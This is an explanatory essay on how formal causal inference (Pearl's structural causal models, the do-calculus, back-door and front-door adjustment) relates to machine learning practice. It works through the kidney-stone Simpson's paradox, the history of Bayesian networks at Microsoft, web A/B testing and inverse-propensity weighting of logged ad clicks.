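# How far formal causal inference shaped machine learning practice

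## What causal inference theory says, and how to tell whether it changed practice

Causal inference is the study of how to learn the effects of actions from data. Records can show that patients on a drug recover more often, or that shoppers who saw an advertisement bought more, without showing that the drug or the advertisement was the cause. From the late 1980s on, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect using equations and arrow diagrams. Pearl later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

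Over the same decades, machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn to predict from examples, grew from a research specialty into an industry. Pearl and others have argued that machine learning needs a theory of causes. It is hard to tell how much practitioners took from that theory, because a paper can cite Pearl without using his work. The answer matters to AI safety, where some researchers study the mathematics of agency, goals and reasoning in the hope that it will later help make AI systems safe. Advocates of such research have named Pearl's work as a precedent.

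### Equations, arrows and the do-operator

The central object is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents everything the modeller left out, and in the simplest models the noise terms are independent of one another. Each equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right, so rearranging it changes its meaning. In ordinary algebra y = 2x and x = y/2 are equivalent, but in an SCM the first says that x causes y and the second that y causes x.

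Take a hospital that treats kidney stones. Let S be the size of a patient's stone, T the treatment and Y success or failure. If doctors look at the stone before they choose, and if the stone's size also affects how well any treatment works, the SCM is

- S = f_S(U_S)
- T = f_T(S, U_T)
- Y = f_Y(S, T, U_Y)

where the U's are the noise terms. The causal graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so here S → T, S → Y and T → Y. It leaves out the form of the functions, which nobody usually knows. Its assumptions lie in the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect.

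Pearl represents an intervention by changing the equations. If a hospital gives everyone treatment A, we replace the second equation with T = A and leave the others alone. Pearl writes this as do(T = A), using the do-operator. P(Y | do(T = A)) is then the chance of success in the altered model, whereas P(Y | T = A) is the success rate among patients who happened to get A in the original one. The two differ when treatment and outcome have a common cause, such as stone size, which Pearl calls a confounder.

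### The kidney-stone data

The example uses real patient data from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which reported on 350 people who had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation (treatment B). A treatment counted as a success if the kidney stones were gone or had shrunk to under 2 mm after three months.

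| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B, keyhole | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B looks better overall, but A does better on both small and large stones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Confounding*, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou attributes it to doctors trying to avoid open surgery and its complications except in patients with very large stones. Three quarters of the A patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the B patients, so B was used mostly on easy cases.

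Back-door adjustment removes the imbalance. It takes the success rate of a treatment within each stone size and averages those rates using the share of each size among all the patients, not just those who got that treatment:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_s P(y | t, s) P(s)

Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. The sums are

- for A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
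- for B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

So A would succeed in about 83% of cases if everyone received it, and B in about 78%. By coincidence, these are nearly the raw figures with the labels swapped. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) works through the same example with the do-operator and gets 0.832 for A, which differs only because of rounding.

The same arithmetic is also used outside Pearl's framework. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works with potential outcomes, a rival formalism described below, and covers the method under its older statistical name, standardization. The graph adds a reason for choosing these columns. "Back-door" paths are paths between treatment and outcome that begin with an arrow *into* the treatment, such as T ← S → Y. A set of variables is safe to adjust for if it blocks every such path and contains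 nothing that the treatment affects.

Adjusting for a variable needs a reason from outside the table, because no calculation on the table can show whether adjusting is right. The same numbers could appear if the two columns recorded, instead of stone size, whether the patient was free of fever the day after the operation. Fever would be an effect of the treatment, on the path T → fever → Y, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that the doctor wants to know. The raw 78% and 83% would then be the right answer, provided nothing else confounded them. A definition of confounding that mentions only association can't separate the two cases either. Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes such a definition from two medical statisticians, Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, in which a third variable confounds when exposure and outcome are both strongly associated with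 it. Fever could meet that test as easily as stone size.

The adjusted figures are still reliable only if the graph is correct. Bottou asks what would happen if the availability of an experienced surgeon had influenced both the choice of operation and its result. We can't check this with the 1986 records, and the conclusion could in principle reverse again.

### Identification and the three rules

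Adjusting for stone size works because the causal effect is identifiable, meaning that only one answer is consistent with both the graph and the data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines a causal quantity as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two SCMs that satisfy those assumptions and produce the same observed distribution also give the same value for that quantity. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how identification can fail, using two SCMs with the same graph, in which X affects Y and an unmeasured variable affects both. The two models produce identical observational data, but setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. An analyst could not tell which model was right by collecting more data of the same kind.

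The do-calculus is Pearl's procedure for determining whether a quantity is identifiable and, if so, computing it. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Each rule applies only if two sets of variables are d-separated in the graph, meaning that every path between them is blocked. Conditioning on a variable Z blocks a path that runs through it as a chain (→ Z →) or a fork (← Z →). A path where two arrows collide at Z (→ Z ←) is already blocked, and conditioning on Z, or on anything Z affects, opens it.

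For any separate sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, the rules, with the arrow deletions as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* spells them out, are:

- **Rule 1.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. In words: after an intervention, drop any observation that has no open path to the outcome.
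- **Rule 2.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z. In words: doing and seeing come to the same thing when no back-door path stays open.
- **Rule 3.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not, once the arrows into X have gone, ancestors of anything in W. In words: drop an action that has no open route to the outcome.

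The kidney-stone formula can be derived in three steps. Ordinary probability gives P(y | do(t)) = Σ_s P(y | do(t), s) P(s | do(t)). Deleting the arrow out of T leaves only one path between T and Y, T ← S → Y, which S blocks, so rule 2 turns P(y | do(t), s) into P(y | t, s). Deleting only the arrow into T leaves one path between T and S, T → Y ← S, which the collision at Y blocks, so rule 3 turns P(s | do(t)) into P(s). In other words, operating on patients does not change the stones they arrived with. The result, Σ_s P(y | t, s) P(s), contains no do-operator, so it can be estimated from the hospital's records alone.

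That derivation did not use rule 1, but a small addition to the example shows how it applies. Suppose an operating-theatre schedule influences which treatment a patient gets and nothing else. If the hospital imposes A on everyone, the schedule is irrelevant to success and rule 1 lets us delete it. In the raw records the schedule is relevant, because a patient who had open surgery on a day when it favoured keyhole operations probably had a large stone.

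Anyone who writes do(t) is using the do-operator, but they are using the do-calculus only if they apply its rules, by hand or through an algorithm. The calculus is more than a three-variable problem needs. It is useful where adjustment fails, as in the front-door formula, which can recover an effect despite an unmeasured confounder. It is also complete, meaning that its rules can derive every identifiable effect.

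Researchers disagree about whether any of this needs its own notation. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture first delivered in 1996, Pearl (2009) holds that "the word cause is not in the vocabulary of probability theory". The title of *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) directly contradicts this view. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) adds a variable to the model that records whether someone is intervening, then derives versions of all three rules directly from the definition of conditional independence. The camps differ less than their rhetoric suggests, since Pearl's own 1995 paper on the calculus includes an equivalent version with intervention variables. Either way, the analyst must add an assumption about what stays fixed when someone acts, because the observed frequencies alone do not contain it.

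### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians and economists define the same effects using potential outcomes. Each patient i has two outcomes from the start, Y_i(A) under open surgery and Y_i(B) under keyhole surgery, and the effect of choosing A over B is the difference Y_i(A) − Y_i(B). Nobody observes both outcomes, so analysts estimate averages over many patients. This requires an assumption, usually ignorability, which means that among patients with the same measured characteristics, treatment is independent of the pair of potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to nonexperimental data in 1974.

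An SCM yields potential outcomes. Y_i(A) is the value the third kidney-stone equation returns for patient i's stone size and noise when T is set to A, and if the noise terms are independent, ignorability given stone size follows. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe the two formalisms as equivalent under common assumptions and compare them to languages, each more convenient in some settings. Pearl calls the language of ignorability "rather opaque", with some reason, since few people can look at a list of hospital variables and judge whether treatment is independent of two outcomes, one of which is always missing. Cinelli and colleagues point out that some assumptions are harder to express in graphs. Until recently it was hard to draw the assumption that encouraging people to take a treatment never causes anyone to refuse it who would otherwise have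 taken it, which is one short inequality in potential outcomes.

The potential-outcomes tradition also made heavy use of the propensity, the probability that a person or system chose a given action in a given situation. In the hospital, a patient with a small stone had an 87 in 357 chance of open surgery, and one with a large stone a 263 in 343 chance. An analyst can weight each successful open surgery by one over that patient's chance of having it, so that each success with a small stone counts as about four. Dividing the weighted total by 700 gives 83.3% again. Zeng and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks*, note that weighting and averaging always agree when the characteristics are discrete. The two can give different answers once the analyst has to estimate the propensities, or the outcomes, with a model that may be wrong.

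### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. Association concerns what one observation implies about another, P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three levels using an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug saves those patients and kills everyone else, but doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients show. At the level of association, the drug looks excellent, because 74% of patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. At the level of intervention, the order reverses, with 25% surviving if everyone takes the drug and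 40% if nobody does. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. Calculating that 2% requires the full equations, since no experiment can give dead patients the other treatment.

The same chapter places ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, at the level of association, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting, at the level of intervention. It also proves that data from a lower level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one, which matters for the later discussion of language models.

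### Grading influence

Mathematics can touch a piece of engineering in several ways, and it helps to grade the contact before arguing about its importance.

The lowest grade is *mention*, where a paper cites causal inference but its code would be the same without the citation. For example, a paper on classifying X-rays might open with a paragraph on Pearl's three levels and cite a textbook, then describe a network trained by minimizing average error on pooled data.

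At the grade of *concept*, an idea from the theory shapes a design. For example, an engineer at a music service might realize that songs at the top of the screen get more plays because they are at the top, sketch an arrow from position to plays, and rebuild the training data so that a song's position is no longer treated as evidence of its quality. The idea has changed the product, even though the engineer has proved nothing and run no causal algorithm.

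*Machinery* means that someone applies one of the theory's theorems or runs one of its algorithms. For example, an analyst at a lender might draw a graph of fifteen variables, run a program that searches it for valid back-door sets, and remove a variable she had meant to include because the program rejected it. The grade would be lower if she had chosen the same variables by judgement and standardized over them, even though the arithmetic would be identical.

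Each case also needs a separate judgment about whether practice would have differed without the theory, because even a high grade does not settle this. Someone may use the do-calculus to derive a formula that epidemiologists have used for years, while a half-remembered idea from a lecture can change a product's direction.

Dates are the easiest evidence to gather, and they are mainly useful for ruling claims out. Trygve Haavelmo introduced the idea of modelling an intervention by changing an equation in a 1943 econometrics paper, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called it "wiping out" in 1960, so Pearl was not the first to propose it. Dates cannot establish influence, though, because two groups may work in the same decade without reading each other's work.

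Authors' own recollections can show what influenced their work. In a passage that Bareinboim and colleagues quote, Pearl recalls a 1991 lecture in Uppsala at which the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed a slide of a causal diagram changing when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl calls the slide the key to the whole account. His recollection is specific and weakens his own claim to originality, so it deserves a lot of weight, much more than a polite citation in an introduction.

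When part of a method has a causal motivation, researchers can run an ablation, an experiment that removes the part and measures how much worse the system performs. If performance does not drop, the causal part was not responsible for the results. However, an ablation cannot show where the idea for a part came from, and a part that works well may have originated outside causal inference.

The existence of another route to the same method is probably the most telling evidence about whether the theory changed practice, and the easiest to overuse. The general formula behind back-door adjustment appears in James Robins's 1986 work in epidemiology as the G-computation formula, nine years before Pearl published the do-calculus, so statisticians would have had the formula without Pearl. But they might not have spread it as fast or explained as clearly which variables to put into it. Another route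 is much stronger evidence when people were already using it than when a critic reconstructs it afterwards.

### Why experiments and potential outcomes get separate credit

Randomized experiments are the hardest case when deciding what to credit to causal inference theory. In an A/B test, a company shows each user one of two versions of a product at random. This fits Pearl's notation perfectly, because random assignment replaces the equation that normally determines which version a user sees, so the version and the outcome have no common cause, measured or not. Every A/B test is therefore an intervention in the language of SCMs, and an enthusiast could claim the whole industry of online experiments as applied causal theory.

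Randomized experiments cannot be credited to later formal theories of causal inference, which described an existing practice in new language. Ronald Fisher and Neyman worked out randomization for agricultural trials in the 1920s and 1930s. Cinelli and colleagues call this work arguably the most impactful research in causal inference, and note that large technology companies now run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year. The economist Guido Imbens, one of Cinelli's coauthors, helped build the potential-outcomes tradition and may be partial, but Pearl also credits Fisher's generation with the randomized experiment.

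Potential outcomes need the same care, because the formalisms are equivalent and it is easy to credit SCMs by mistake. Researchers can translate a result about ignorability into a graph, which makes it look like a result about SCMs. Zeng and Wang treat potential outcomes, graphs and structural equations as separate communities that developed for different purposes, and trace inverse probability weighting to work by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952. An engineer who logs the probability of showing each advertisement and weights clicks by the inverse of that probability is using this older idea. Crediting SCMs as well would require some evidence that a graph, or Pearl's account of interventions, changed what the engineer did.

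## 1985 to 2012: the theory is completed while web companies turn to experiments

Pearl made two large contributions to computing, Bayesian networks and a theory of causation, and people often credit them as one. Bayesian networks, which he developed in the 1980s, let a computer reason from uncertain evidence, and companies were shipping products built on them by the mid-1990s. The causal theory grew out of those networks but had far fewer users.

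### Bayesian networks and the meaning of their arrows

In the early 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems out of hand-written if-then rules. The systems were brittle, and it was hard to find which rule had caused a wrong answer. Probability was the obvious alternative, but a full probability table for thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that when Pearl spoke about probability at a 1985 conference, the attendees who shared his outlook were outsiders in AI.

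A Bayesian network avoids the giant table. It has an arrow diagram with no loops, and for each variable it stores only the probabilities of its values given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any combination:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

This formula does not require the arrows to represent causes. For example, an office printer's icon usually turns grey when the network connection fails. We can draw connection → icon and store P(connection) and P(icon | connection), or draw icon → connection and store P(icon) and P(connection | icon). Both diagrams give the same joint probabilities, so we can use either one equally well to infer from a grey icon that the connection is probably down. They differ only when we use them to predict the effect of an action, because the second diagram, if we read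 its arrow as causal, implies that repainting the icon would reconnect the printer.

People who built early Bayesian networks usually chose to draw the arrows from cause to effect because experts found that natural. As a result, these networks are easy to mistake for applications of causal theory.

### Printers, photocopiers and a paper clip

In 1993 Microsoft hired Horvitz, David Heckerman and Jack Breese, three leading builders of Bayesian networks. Helm reported in the Los Angeles Times (*Improbable Inspiration*, 1996) that Bill Gates had told a colleague that expertise in these networks was Microsoft's competitive advantage. Peter Hart of Ricoh told the newspaper that his system let the company's copier help desk answer twice as many questions in almost half the time. Microsoft (1999) credited Heckerman's group with the "answer wizard" in Office 95 and Office 97, which many users saw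 as a cartoon paper clip, and with the troubleshooters in Windows 98. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse reported in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (1994) that the method also worked on photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines.

A troubleshooting program has to choose which part to check first. In the simplest version, exactly one part is faulty, and the program has the probability p that each part is the faulty one and the time C needed to check it. Checking the parts in descending order of p/C finds the fault in the least time on average. A loose cable that is 20% likely and takes one minute to check comes before a corrupted driver that is 50% likely and takes ten.

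Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, recognized that an ordinary Bayesian network could not handle repairs, because a repair is an intervention and what the user saw before it may no longer be true afterwards. They made two copies of the network, one for before the repair and one for after, and cut the arrows into whatever the technician had changed. Extra nodes shared by both copies represented the unknown mechanisms. For example, a grey printer icon might be working properly and showing that the printer is disconnected, or it might be stuck on grey regardless of the connection. Reconnecting the printer turns the icon back to normal only if the icon is working properly.

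This is very close to an SCM, with the mechanism nodes as the noise terms, so it counts as influence at the grade of concept. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Pearl. Breese and Heckerman traced the idea to their own earlier work and cited papers by Pearl and others as related. For many devices they also skipped the second copy and used an approximation that they could compute with ordinary inference in the original network. They did not need the do-calculus, because people who understood the device had supplied the arrows and the probabilities, so there was no effect left to identify. The do-calculus also did not exist when the first of these systems went into use.

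In 1999 Heckerman imagined offering patients two drugs, letting them choose, and working out from the results which was better. He also planned to use data from a school-choice programme in Milwaukee to test whether choice improved education. A Microsoft profile of him describes this as a personal interest, separate from his work on Microsoft's products.

### What the do-calculus adds to adjustment

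If the arrows represent causes and every variable is measured, predicting the effect of an action is easy, because setting X by hand removes X's factor from the product above and leaves the others unchanged. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, published this result in 1993 as the Manipulation Theorem. They had turned the economists' "wiping out" of equations into the deletion of arrows, the idea on the slide that Pearl saw in Uppsala. They also worked on inferring the graph from data, most famously with the PC algorithm.

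The do-calculus was meant for causal problems that unmeasured variables make hard. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) opens with an example in which oat farmers fumigate their soil against eelworms. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat, so nobody can run a randomized experiment, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured.

The best-known formula it yields is the front-door formula, which can be illustrated with smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y). Suppose an unmeasured gene U makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar. The graph is X → Z → Y, with U → X and U → Y. Back-door adjustment is impossible because blocking the open path X ← U → Y would require data on U.

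The derivation begins with ordinary probability, which splits the effect into two parts:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

1. **Smoking to tar.** Delete the arrow out of X. The only remaining path from X to Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collision at Y blocks it. Rule 2 therefore gives P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).
2. **Turn the observed tar into an action.** Delete the arrows into X and out of Z. No path connects Z to Y, so rule 2, used in reverse, gives P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)).
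3. **Drop the action on smoking.** Delete the arrows into X and into Z. No path connects X to Y, so rule 3 gives P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)). Once somebody has fixed the tar, forcing people to smoke makes no difference.
4. **Tar to cancer.** The back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y is open, but X is on it and we have measured X. Adjusting for smoking, just as the hospital adjusted for stone size, gives P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′). This step again uses rules 2 and 3. The prime marks that the sum runs over everybody's smoking habits, whatever value x we are asking about.

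Putting the parts together gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

which contains neither a do-operator nor the gene.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Let half the population smoke, and let 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar. The cancer rates are:

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 20% |
| Smokers | 30% | 40% |

In the raw data, 39% of smokers get cancer and 11% of non-smokers do, a gap of 28 points. The inner sum of the formula gives a cancer rate of 30% if everyone had tar and 20% if nobody did. We then weight these rates by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar, which gives 29% if everyone smoked and 21% if nobody did. So smoking accounts for 8 of the 28 points in this imaginary population, and the gene accounts for the rest.

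Statisticians had long warned against adjusting for anything that the treatment affects, and the fever in the kidney-stone example shows why. Tar is such a variable, but the formula uses it in two stages instead of simply averaging over it. An analyst who knew only back-door adjustment would have given up on this problem. The formula requires strong assumptions, however. If smoking also damages the lungs in some way that bypasses tar, the formula gives a wrong answer, and the error may not be detectable from data on these three variables.

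### Completeness

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. If an analyst failed to remove the do-operator from an expression, the effect might be unidentifiable, or she might have missed the right sequence of steps. In 2006 two teams independently proved that the rules were enough. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* gave a graphical test for when an effect is identifiable and an algorithm to compute it. Huang and Valtorta published their proof in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*.

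Huang and Valtorta's argument relies on an algorithm that groups measured variables linked by unmeasured causes and tries to compute each group's contribution separately. In the smoking graph, smoking and cancer form one group because they share the gene, and tar forms its own. Tar contributes P(z | x). The other group contributes P(x′) P(y | x′, z), which the algorithm sums over x′ to isolate cancer. It then multiplies the two results and sums over z, which gives the front-door formula again without guessing which rule to try next.

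They had already proved that whenever this algorithm fails, the effect is unidentifiable. The remaining task was to show that rules 2 and 3, with ordinary probability, can reproduce every step the algorithm takes. Together, these results imply that if the rules can't identify an effect, no other method can do so from the same graph and data. Rule 1 is unnecessary because rule 2 can always turn an observation into an action, which rule 3 can then delete.

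Completeness concerns what can be identified from the graph alone. If we add a direct arrow from smoking to cancer, the effect can't be identified without further assumptions. The theorem also applies only to particular kinds of input, such as full data on all the measured variables. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirmed the 2006 result but proved that completeness fails for arbitrary mixtures of data. In their counterexample, three tables, each covering two of four variables, uniquely determine a fourth table, but no sequence of the do-calculus rules can derive it. They compare this to polynomial equations of the fifth degree, which have solutions but no general formula in radicals.

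### Web companies randomize

The farmers in Pearl's oat example would not let anyone randomize their plots, but web companies could randomize their visitors, usually without the visitors knowing. Pearl complained in his 1996 lecture that the randomized experiment was the only causal concept mainstream statistics permitted, but web companies usually needed no other.

*Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Google, Netflix and Yandex among the firms that invested in A/B testing over the previous two decades. At Microsoft, a group led by the machine-learning researcher Ron Kohavi promoted A/B testing and published a manual for it, *Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues, 2009). Gates, who had boasted of Bayesian networks in 1996, wrote in 2008 that the company should be doing far more A/B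 testing. A few years later, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was running more than 200 experiments at once, according to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013).

Random assignment leaves no back-door paths, so rule 2 of the do-calculus gives P(y | do(t)) = P(y | t). The analyst only has to compare two averages, which Fisher could have done without the rule.

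A firm that can easily randomize has good reasons to rely on experiments alone. Pearl acknowledged in 1995 that observational data usually cannot test the assumptions in a causal graph, and a randomized comparison does not depend on them. Web companies also look for very small effects. With a million visitors on each version, of whom about 5% buy something, the standard error of the difference in purchase rates is about 0.03 percentage points, so the test can detect a gain of 0.1 points. In an observational study, a single omitted confounder could easily produce a bias larger than that gain. Most importantly, the firm usually wants to know the effect of something new. If no visitor has seen the redesigned page, past records cannot identify its effect, however good the graph.

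### Where randomization runs out

Some actions are too expensive, too slow or too unfair to randomize, and others have already happened. A shop that wants to know what doubling the price of toothpaste would do can't rely on earlier price rises, since those may have come when supplies were short and every rival was charging more too. Pearl and Mackenzie use this example in *The Book of Why* to argue that a causal model with data on market conditions can sometimes replace the experiment. They think this is little known, even in Silicon Valley. The approach can work, but the shop would have to know and measure the conditions that mattered.

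In other cases the firm can randomize an invitation but not the behaviour itself. It can prompt a random half of its users to watch a tutorial, but it can't make them watch. The prompt is then an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. In Pearl's analysis, if unmeasured traits affect both who watches and who benefits, the graph alone gives only upper and lower bounds on the tutorial's effect. To get a single number, analysts must add an assumption, such as the one from the potential-outcomes framework that the prompt never deters anyone who would otherwise have watched.

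Even a perfectly randomized experiment can miss effects that take longer to appear than the test lasts. Showing more advertisements may raise revenue during a two-week test but drive users away over the next two years. A firm that relies on a quick measure, such as visits per week, assumes that the change affects long-run loyalty only through those visits, much as the front-door formula assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar. A causal graph makes this assumption explicit. The firm can instead keep a small random group on the old version for a year or more, which takes longer but doesn't require causal theory.

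Users may also affect each other. If a taxi app gives half its riders a discount, those riders may take the nearest drivers and leave the other half waiting, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The usual SCM does not fix this, because it treats each rider as a separate draw from the same equations. Firms can run a better experiment by randomizing whole cities or blocks of time instead of individual riders, and this requires no do-calculus.

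### The Turing Award and the state of the theory in 2012

In March 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named Pearl the winner of the 2011 Turing Award. The official citation, reproduced in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Judea Pearl*, honours him for "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning", which treats his work on probability and his work on causation as one contribution. The ACM's longer announcement, which Gianchandani (2012) reprinted in *ACM Names Judea Pearl 2011 Turing Award Winner*, mentioned both, but the applications it listed, from medical diagnosis to gene expression, were examples of handling uncertainty. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge author wins coveted computing award* quotes Alfred Spector, a vice president at Google, who also spoke about uncertainty and named self-driving cars, speech recognition and machine translation as applications. Crediting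 Pearl for speech recognition is imprecise. Most speech recognizers of the time used hidden Markov models, a kind of Bayesian network, but engineers had adopted them in the 1970s, before Pearl's work.

That August, Pearl told the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference that the completeness results had settled the problem of identifying effects from a graph without assumptions about the form of the equations. He turned to new uses for the rules, including "transportability", the application of an experiment's results to a different population. If a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age z, and New Yorkers are older but respond the same way at each age, the effect in New York is Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), where P* is New York's age distribution. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the kidney-stone example, with weights taken from the new population.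 In harder cases, the do-calculus can determine whether any such formula exists.

The problem of transferring causal findings from one population to another would later attract machine-learning researchers, but in 2012 Pearl was still trying to persuade statisticians. He put some of his Turing Award money into a contest to improve the teaching of causal inference in introductory statistics courses, as he told Amstat News in *Turing Award Winner, Longtime ASA Member Talks Causal Inference*. By then the theory of identification was essentially finished, but it had found little use in machine learning.

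## 2010 to 2018: learning from logged clicks in advertising, search and recommendation

A company that places ads on web pages logs which ad it showed and whether the visitor clicked, but not how the visitor would have responded to other ads. An engineer with a new rule for choosing ads can't look up how it would have done, because it would often have chosen different ads. She has the same problem as a doctor who wants to know how the kidney-stone patients would have done under the other operation.

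An A/B test is one way to evaluate a change, but Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) complained in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of Microsoft's advertising system, that each test required a complete implementation of the change and typically took a couple of months. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how a new policy would perform. It works best if the old policy chose actions partly at random and the system logged the probabilities.

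### Inverse-propensity weighting

Suppose a site has two ads, one for running shoes and one for umbrellas. Its system shows the shoe ad to sports readers with probability 0.8 and to news readers with probability 0.2, and otherwise shows the umbrella ad. A thousand visits produce this invented log:

| | Shoe ad | Umbrella ad |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sports readers | 40 clicks in 400 displays | 12 clicks in 100 displays |
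| 500 news readers | 2 clicks in 100 displays | 16 clicks in 400 displays |
| All readers | 42 in 500 (8.4%) | 28 in 500 (5.6%) |

The umbrella ad did better with both groups, although the shoe ad looks better overall. To estimate what would happen if everyone saw the umbrella ad, we divide each umbrella click by the probability of showing that reader the umbrella ad. The 12 clicks from sports readers count as 12/0.2 = 60 and the 16 from news readers as 16/0.8 = 20, for a total of 80 clicks per thousand visits, or 8%. The same calculation for the shoe ad gives 40/0.8 + 2/0.2 = 60, or 6%.

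The general formula takes two lines. Let x be what the system knows about the visitor, a the ad, r the result (1 for a click), p(a | x) the probability with which the old policy showed the ad, and π(a | x) the probability under the new one. The new policy's click rate is

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[r | x, a] = Σₓ Σₐ P(x) p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × E[r | x, a]

The second expression only multiplies and divides by p(a | x). But P(x) p(a | x) is how often each combination of visitor and ad turns up in the log, so we can estimate the whole sum with an average over the n logged visits:

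V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the inverse-propensity estimator, usually shortened to IPS, for inverse propensity scoring. It uses the same weighting that gave 83% for open surgery. But the website's own program drew the random number, so its engineers, unlike the hospital's analyst, know the propensities exactly and know that no hidden confounder affected the draw.

The estimator is right on average, but it can be far off on any particular log. Suppose the system had shown the umbrella ad to sports readers with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2. About five of the 500 would see it, and at a 12% click rate the log would most likely contain no clicks from them, which would put the estimate near 2% when the correct answer is still 8%. A single click would count as 100 and raise the estimate to about 12%, and two clicks would raise it to 22%. For an ad with click rate θ shown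 with probability p, the variance of each reader's contribution is θ/p − θ², so cutting p from 0.2 to 0.01 makes it about twenty times larger, and if p is zero, the log contains no data on the ad for those readers to reweight.

### Yahoo's random bucket

Yahoo used a simple form of this method on its front page, where a panel highlighted one news article from a pool of about twenty. Yahoo picked the article at random for a small share of visits. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) used those visits to test LinUCB, an algorithm that predicts each article's click rate from the reader's characteristics and favours articles whose predicted rates are still uncertain.

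The test replays the random log one visit at a time. If LinUCB picks the article the visitor saw, the evaluator counts the visit and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise it discards the visit. Because the logged articles were chosen at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of those LinUCB would have had on the live site. On about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored readers' characteristics. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles got 20% more clicks than that method.

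Replay is IPS with equal propensities. If twenty articles are equally likely to be shown, each matching visit has a weight of 20, and the other nineteen in every twenty visits have a weight of zero and are discarded. Dividing by the total weight then gives the plain average over the matches.

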